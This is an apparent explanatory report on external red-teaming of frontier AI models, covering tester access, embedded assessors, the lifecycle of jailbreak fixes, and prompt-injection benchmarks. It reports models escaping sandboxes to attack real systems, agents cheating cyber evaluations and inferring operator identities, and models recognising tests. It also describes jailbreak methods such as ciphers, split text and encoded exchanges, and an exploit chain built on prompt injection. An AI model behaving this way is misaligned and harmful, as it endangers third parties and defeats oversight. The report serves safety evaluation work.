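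Developers and testers can separate these questions by rerunning the finished attack from an ordinary account with every safeguard on. If it works, anyone who obtains the attack can use it. The rerun doesn't measure how hard the attack was to discover. The numbers of attempts and flags during the original search are better evidence of that, and a report that includes both is much more useful than one that states only that the testers found a universal jailbreak.

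Too little access, on the other hand, can cause testers to miss risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons such tests are insufficient: a model can do damage inside the company before release, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

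Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its examples are more about models that misbehave on their own than about users who jailbreak them. But its point about procedures also applies to jailbreaks, because a tester who doesn't know how quickly staff respond to a flag can't say whether they would ban a user after ten dangerous answers or after a thousand.

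The simplest remedy is for testers to state what they received, so that readers can decide how much a result should count. METR (2026) does this at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API (an interface for sending requests from a program). It also provided the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR adds that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

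### When the test environment fails

Testers need a safe place to use this access, so cyber tests normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with imitation targets. In the summer of 2026, several sandboxes failed, and models instructed to attack practice systems reached real ones.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Irregular's configuration error was one cause. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

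This can happen only if the environment leaves a route to the outside and the model takes it without regard for the limits of the exercise. Tighter isolation removes routes but does not change the model's behaviour, so the next configuration error could have the same result.

UK AISI already had reason to worry about both. In April 2026 it reported running an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that looks for shortcuts to a good score is likely to notice an open connection.

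These failures matter for access because cyber testers often want models with the protections removed. A developer that supplies one has to rely on the security of the tester's network as well as its own. If the sandbox fails, the model can attack other people's systems without any refusal training or classifier to stop it, and the developer will share the blame.

In August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts.

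Anthropic's response affected outside testers more directly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also planned an independent review with METR. On October 1, UK AISI published an update about security changes to its evaluations of frontier models and described the work as incomplete.

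During a halt of this kind, models keep improving while nobody outside the company tests them. Developers can instead bring the tester to the model, so that the model runs in fewer places. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. On-site testing helps only if the developer's containment is better than the tester's, and OpenAI's own containment failed that summer too.

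### Inside OpenAI, July to August 2026

Working inside the developer's offices gives outside testers the deepest access so far. Embedded assessors can read internal code, question the engineers who wrote it and follow unexpected leads, all of which are hard to do with a fixed list of permissions. The risk for the developer is that assessors will pass what they learn to a rival.

METR had been moving towards this arrangement for about a year. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming some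 of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial embedded evaluation from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak with some of the technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

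The publication terms were stricter than the access terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary came out on October 22, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended.

These terms may have been reasonable for a first attempt. OpenAI could speak more openly with the testers if it knew that little would become public, and it got a detailed report to act on. But the public has to take more on trust. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and they noted that they had not verified the fixes. A return visit to check them would be easy to add to any future agreement.

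### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix findings before publication. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

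ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the firms may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI provides these "based on what each evaluation needs", so an assessor may not get everything on the list.

Apollo Research has the most fully described agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

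METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the relevant checkpoints, but the assessment does not cover other runs in this phase, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to have METR assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training.

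Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which he takes as a sign of its motives.

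All four mainly assess how models behave during training and inside the company, rather than look for jailbreaks that a customer could use. The assessments therefore do not replace the kind of access that UK AISI had in 2025. Their rules still matter for red teaming because a jailbreak tester inside the company would need many of the same things, such as access to monitoring records and candid conversations with engineers.

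Apollo's terms for those conversations are unusually specific. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak with freely. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor missed a whole class of actions for two weeks, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must establish the fact independently or get OpenAI's formal confirmation, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

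This rule has some merit, since an engineer can be mistaken and a published rumour would be hard to correct, but it also gives OpenAI influence over testimony about its own failures. The right to report a refusal limits that influence. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work "essential" to the pilot. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

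### Criticism of the November agreements, and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where an ordinary employee would learn about many problems before anyone wrote a formal report.

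Tomek Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He may not be neutral, since he was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired. But he had also been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most what such researchers need.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its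 parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

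The reply is partly convincing, because a company can reasonably start with a limited pilot, particularly when outsiders will see unreleased models, and a request process is better than a fixed list of names. But the reply does not address the complaint about Slack. The lack of an agreed standard is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because OpenAI had two examples to work from. METR had published a proposal in October, and Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement with METR a month before OpenAI's.

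Mowshowitz is probably right that one can welcome the agreements and still think they fall short of what Altman promised. Whether they are a first step or a retreat depends on what OpenAI gives outside testers access to in the next phase.

### Anthropic's three levels

METR's access at Anthropic is closer to an employee's than Apollo's is at OpenAI, where Apollo has to start from an approved list. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would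 with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR and Redwood did not have this right in their pilot at OpenAI.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three levels:

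- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
- METR's level adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

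Biosecurity specialists such as SecureBio are among the people best placed to judge a dangerous jailbreak, but SecureBio currently works under the most restrictive terms. Anthropic may widen its access after the review. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, that would include adversarial testing, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because with employee-level access they face as many documents as an employee does. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

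The investigation of the Hugging Face attack ran into this problem. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the three outside researchers two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

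## How a testing campaign runs, from first attack to fix

A red-teaming campaign normally has six steps: scoping, attack, report, triage, fix and retest. The outside testers attack the system and write the reports, the developer triages the reports and fixes the problems, and both take part in the scoping and the retest. They usually repeat the steps, because every fix changes the system.

### The six steps

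During scoping, the developer and the testers agree on what would count as breaking the safeguards. They need a list of requests that the safeguards should block and a rubric for grading the answers. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), the company supplied some of the requests and rubrics for that model's biological tests, and experts developed other rubrics.

Both sides also have to decide what kind of attacker the testers represent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest attack that this attacker could credibly mount within a stated budget. Testers who try only simple prompts show the developer little about how the safeguards would hold up against an expert, while testers with far more time and computing power than any plausible attacker can make the risk look worse than it is. A scoping mistake rarely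 delays a campaign, so it can go unnoticed until somebody misreads the result.

The testers then look for ways past the safeguards, by hand or with automated tools. They can lose days if the developer's systems ban their accounts or the developer sends them the wrong version.

When an attack works, the testers send the developer a record detailed enough to repeat it. Contracted firms and government institutes already know whom to tell, but independent researchers often don't. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related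 risks. Few of the 264 can be frontier developers, so these figures are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

In triage, the developer reproduces the attack, judges how serious it is and passes it to whoever can fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage version. A jailbreak first has to produce prohibited output on several different requests. OpenAI then tries it on longer hacking tasks from benchmarks such as CyberGym, and gives the highest priority to jailbreaks that still work there. A jailbreak that produces one prohibited paragraph but fails partway through a longer task is much less useful to an attacker.

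Triage stalls when companies haven't prepared for the reports. According to Professional Security, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn that companies might not handle reported bypasses properly without the right groundwork. For Astra, OpenAI relies on a 24-hour rapid-response programme.

The developer's engineers then fix the problem, which can take an afternoon or require new training. They may hesitate if the fix would also block many harmless requests. In the retest, someone repeats the attack on the fixed system, and ideally the testers also try to get around the fix. The retest is the easiest step to skip because it comes last, often just before a release date.

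### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025

Most of the public evidence about the 2025 campaigns comes from posts the developers published that September. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that refers readers to the companies for details. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, also referred readers to the companies. The institutes therefore seem content with the companies' accounts, but they published very little that readers could use to check them.

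UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI did not tie the work to either launch. The institute's team combined biosecurity specialists with experts in attacking AI systems, since someone skilled at extracting an answer may not know whether it would work in a laboratory.

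The UK AISI team looked for universal jailbreaks in prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the team attacked again. The team met with OpenAI's technical staff roughly weekly to work on particular problems, and OpenAI built custom test configurations to follow up on the team's findings. With less frequent contact, the team could have spent weeks on a weakness that OpenAI had already fixed.

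UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of fix, including engineering changes to the product. By testing the whole product as well as individual replies, the institute found mistakes in OpenAI's configuration that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A better classifier would probably not have helped with these mistakes.

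Other fixes corrected how OpenAI had implemented its policy enforcement. OpenAI gives no example, but one might be a sound rule that the software applied too narrowly.

In the remaining cases, OpenAI gave its classifiers focused training. UK AISI had found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, partly by hand and partly with automated techniques, and OpenAI used this set both to improve the monitors and to measure them. OpenAI does not say whether it used every example for both purposes. If it did, a good score would mainly show that the monitors had learned those examples.

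OpenAI reports that, by the end, UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger because universal attacks now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI does not quantify the improvement.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his UK AISI team's work with several developers, Davies says the team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. He doesn't name the models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same contrast as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. Part of that difference arose because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. Davies calls time a rough measure.

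Davies's team had still broken every model it tried, and the improvement was narrow. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers to requests within the developer's definition of biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable.

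### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent shows how easily a triage team could underrate a weakness. In July 2025 the centre found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. Under certain circumstances, these flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

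At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, because other protections in the product would block them. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with an agent hijack, or indirect prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but even a much lower success rate would have been serious, since an attacker can usually try again on another user.

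A conventional security tester could have stopped after finding the two flaws. If the team had reported them then, OpenAI might reasonably have put both near the bottom of its list. But CAISI had experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The repair was probably fast partly because of the kind of flaw. Engineers can fix faulty software directly, and an attack that depends on several weaknesses fails if any one of them is removed. OpenAI does not specify which parts it repaired or whether CAISI tried the attack again. It could not have made the agent immune to hijacking in a day, so a hijacker might still have been able to exploit a different software flaw.

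### The classifiers that Anthropic rebuilt

UK AISI and CAISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic describes five kinds of findings and what it did about each.

| What the institutes found | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that used false annotations to mislead the classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
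| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Ciphers, substituted characters and similar disguises | Improved detection of disguised content, whatever the encoding |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, for example by breaking up harmful text | Made targeted changes to the filters |
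| An effective universal jailbreak that an automated system developed from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The prompt injections in the first row came from the user, and their target was the classifier that reads the conversation.

Anthropic restructured the architecture rather than blocking only the encoded jailbreak, because it saw the jailbreak as one example of a wider class of vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't describe the new architecture, but a hypothetical case illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a classifier checks each message separately, and an attacker spreads a harmful exchange over several messages that look innocent on their own. The developer can train the classifier on this exchange and every later one that testers report, but the classifier will still lack the context it needs. The contextual checks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*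 are one change that addresses the cause.

Anthropic does not report how long any of these attacks took to develop, how often they worked, or whether the institutes confirmed the fixes. Its account is therefore good evidence of the kinds of weakness such classifiers can have, but much weaker evidence that those weaknesses are gone.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before the model's release and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request the company had provided, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, and the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

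To its credit, OpenAI reported this failure itself, but it launched the model without independent confirmation of the most important repair. In the same system card, OpenAI says the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from other external campaigns. That claim does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak. A month later, OpenAI recommended that evaluators report which safeguard configuration they tested, and this case is a good argument for doing so.

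The two sides completed several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

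OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Each new round let the institute test the previous fixes, but OpenAI reports no independent retest of the final fixes.

Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch. This is compatible with UK AISI's less reassuring result, because OpenAI could fix every reported jailbreak and still expect another in the next round. UK AISI's forecast is more useful to someone deciding how far to rely on the safeguards, because a new attacker may use jailbreaks that OpenAI hasn't seen.

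These results look worse than UK AISI's verdict on the biological safeguards a year earlier. One reason may be that harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones, since defenders also look for vulnerabilities and build attacks to test them. GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have caught and 80.6% of the cyber cases on OpenAI's own sets of difficult examples. The examples differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

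The testers had also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Six hours of work in 2026 may therefore produce a stronger attack than six hours in 2025. Davies says that over his team's first two years, attackers became more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. A constant breaking time could therefore hide improvement in the safeguards, though that improvement would help the developer little if criminals improved as quickly.

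### Patching one attack or removing a class

Suppose a tester hides a prohibited request in a simple cipher and the classifier misses it. The developer can stop that attack by training the classifier to recognise the cipher, but the tester may return the next day with a different one. To stop the whole class of attacks, the developer has to make the system recognise disguised content in general, which Anthropic tried to do after the institutes' cipher attacks.

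The right fix depends on the cause. If harmful material gets through because of a wrong setting, correcting the setting may be enough. But if a classifier lacks the information to recognise a whole type of attack, a patch blocks only the example that reached the developer. A patch is still useful when that example is already circulating, and the developer can ship one while working on a better fix.

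A retest of a class-wide fix also has to be more demanding. Rerunning old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did for its Astra model, can show that earlier repairs still hold, but not how the system will respond to a new attack. OpenAI partly addresses this in its Astra jailbreak tests by drawing half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacking system it had not used to generate training data. Astra therefore could not simply have learned that system's attack patterns. An outside team that knew about the repair and tried to defeat it would be a harder test.

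Broader fixes can inconvenience ordinary users. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether it is harmful. This goes further than patching individual jailbreaks, because an attacker who disguises the words may not be able to disguise the internal activity behind them. But UK AISI expects similar jailbreaks, which suggests that the fixes did not eliminate this type of attack.

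### Why continuing work finds more

A single test before launch usually ends before the developer has finished its fixes, so the testers never get to attack them. When testing continues, each round starts from the repaired system, and the testers can also revisit old failures. CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent began with two flaws that its team found after the product's launch and at first considered useless.

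Experience with a developer's systems also helps. Anthropic found that sustained collaboration let outside teams learn the system in depth and uncover more complex vulnerabilities. OpenAI similarly argues for using the same private firms over many launches, because those firms already know how the company classifies harmful requests and how its safeguards work, and don't have to relearn this for every model.

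Developers have good reason not to rely only on familiar testers. A team that has spent two years with one developer may return to methods that worked before, and the developer may get better at stopping that team than at stopping anyone else. The developers and institutes that praise long partnerships also want them to continue, and they have not published a comparison with one-off tests. A fairly simple comparison would be to give a new team the same access and the same number of hours on the final system after the regular testers had finished, then count how many of the new team's jailbreaks the regular testers had missed.

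## Automated attackers and how their success is measured

An automated attacker is a program, often a language model, that proposes an attack and uses the target's response to propose the next one. It can make enough attempts to measure how often an attack works. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking automates the search for jailbreaks, but developers publish more detailed figures on prompt injection, partly because success is easier to check. For example, if a planted email is meant to make an agent forward a bank statement, a program can check whether the agent forwarded it.

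### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks that testers write in advance. It takes little work to repeat, and it allows fair comparisons because every model faces the same attacks. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the target's defences, as a real adversary would. Its results are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill as well as the target's weaknesses.

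The two methods can give very different impressions of the same defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to resist prompt injection. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to break on an unprotected model. Even so, the first figure alone would have overstated how well the defence worked.

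Automated attackers also tend to produce similar attacks. The same researchers ran two published attack tools against one small model on 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested each version with attacks not used in its training. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the version trained on the smaller one.

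The researchers attribute this to the tool repeatedly rewording a trick once it works, so a larger collection can contain more copies without more ideas. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. A claim that a model has faced "thousands of successful attacks" therefore means little unless the tester also counts the distinct techniques.

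A low attack success rate also doesn't show whether the agent can still do its job. Under one attack in this study, a detector that discarded suspicious documents blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence. But with the detector in place, the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks, because the detector had discarded documents the agent needed.

### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark and its successor

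Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is a fixed set of attacks drawn from a 2025 public competition against agents running on 22 frontier models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in thirty, made an agent break its rules. The benchmark's attacks, however, had a success rate near 100% against every agent the organisers tested.

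The figures differ mainly because the organisers kept attacks that had already worked well. A benchmark built this way is meant to compare models on the same attacks and show whether newer models resist them better. It cannot estimate how often an ordinary attack succeeds.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, performed on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, a summary of its system card titled *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a success rate on ART of 0.1% for one attempt and still close to zero for a hundred.

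By then ART could no longer distinguish one new Claude model from the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the company had replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI). Gray Swan built IPI with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers, again from attacks that people had found in its competitions. It tests whether an agent can be tricked into doing irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

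Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports results on an enlarged version of IPI with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Each result is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
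| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's dedicated prompt-injection defences but with the classifiers that block cyber and biological misuse. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards, so the conditions don't obviously favour Claude.

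Fable 5.1's single-attempt figure is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer successes would change it noticeably. Even a large set of attacks gives only a rough estimate of the success rate when almost all of them fail.

The choice of attacks also affects the score. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a version of IPI with 28 scenarios. The rate was 4.8% in September, but by then Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the blocking classifiers had been turned on, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became more vulnerable.

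To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic omits models that competitors attacked directly while creating the current set of attacks. Those models usually score worse because people tailored the attacks to them.

### From one attempt to a hundred

The number of attempts changes a success rate so much that it's worth working through the arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

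1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its agent resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed.

This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose a developer tests its agent in ten scenarios. Attacks succeed 10% of the time when the agent handles invoices and never succeed in the other nine scenarios. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the invoice scenario and in none of the others. That is only 10% of the scenarios, and another thousand attempts would not raise it.

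Two different products can therefore have the same average. A persistent attacker puts every customer of the first at risk, while most customers of the second are safe and only those who use the agent for invoices should stop until the developer fixes it. Readers can tell the two apart only if the tester reports how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

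Real results often resemble the second product. If all scenarios were alike, Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7% would give 99% after 100 independent attempts, but The Decoder reports 63%. Similarly, Anthropic gives a single-attempt IPI rate of 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula would give 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

Putting an average success rate into the formula generally overstates the risk when some scenarios are harder than others, because most extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack has already succeeded or never will. The formula can also understate the risk when an attacker learns from failure, because the attempts are then not independent and the fiftieth is more likely to succeed than the first.

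Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The same model may process every copy while doing much the same task, so the email could compromise almost all of the inboxes or almost none, rather than the one or so expected from a 0.1% success rate. An attacker who can test emails beforehand will also send the most effective one. For an attack on this scale, the success rate of the best attack therefore matters more than the average across all attacks.

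### Shade on three surfaces

Anthropic's other instrument for measuring prompt injection is Shade, an adaptive tool from Gray Swan. Shade's attacking agents improve through automated search, training on their own successes and failures, and ideas from human red teamers. Anthropic reports the results separately for each "surface", the kind of environment an agent works in. Surfaces include coding, where the agent reads and edits software, and computer use, where it looks at a screen and clicks and types as a person would.

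Shade is less adaptive in Anthropic's coding test than the term suggests, because Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against older Claude models and doesn't retrain it before using it on the newest ones. It has therefore learned the older models' weaknesses, which probably makes new models look safer than they are. CAISI reports that attacks developed against robust models in a Gray Swan competition often worked on weaker models, but that attacks developed against weaker models didn't carry over to robust ones in the same way.

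The table gives the September results for two models with "thinking" on, meaning they write out their reasoning before acting. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The browser test, which Anthropic built itself, doesn't use Shade.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, injection defences off | Fable 5.1, defences on | Opus 5, defences off | Opus 5, defences on |
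|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Anthropic's test | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

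In the coding and computer-use tests, "defences on" means Anthropic ran probes, which inspect tool outputs and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, it means auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifiers for cyber and biological misuse were on in every column.

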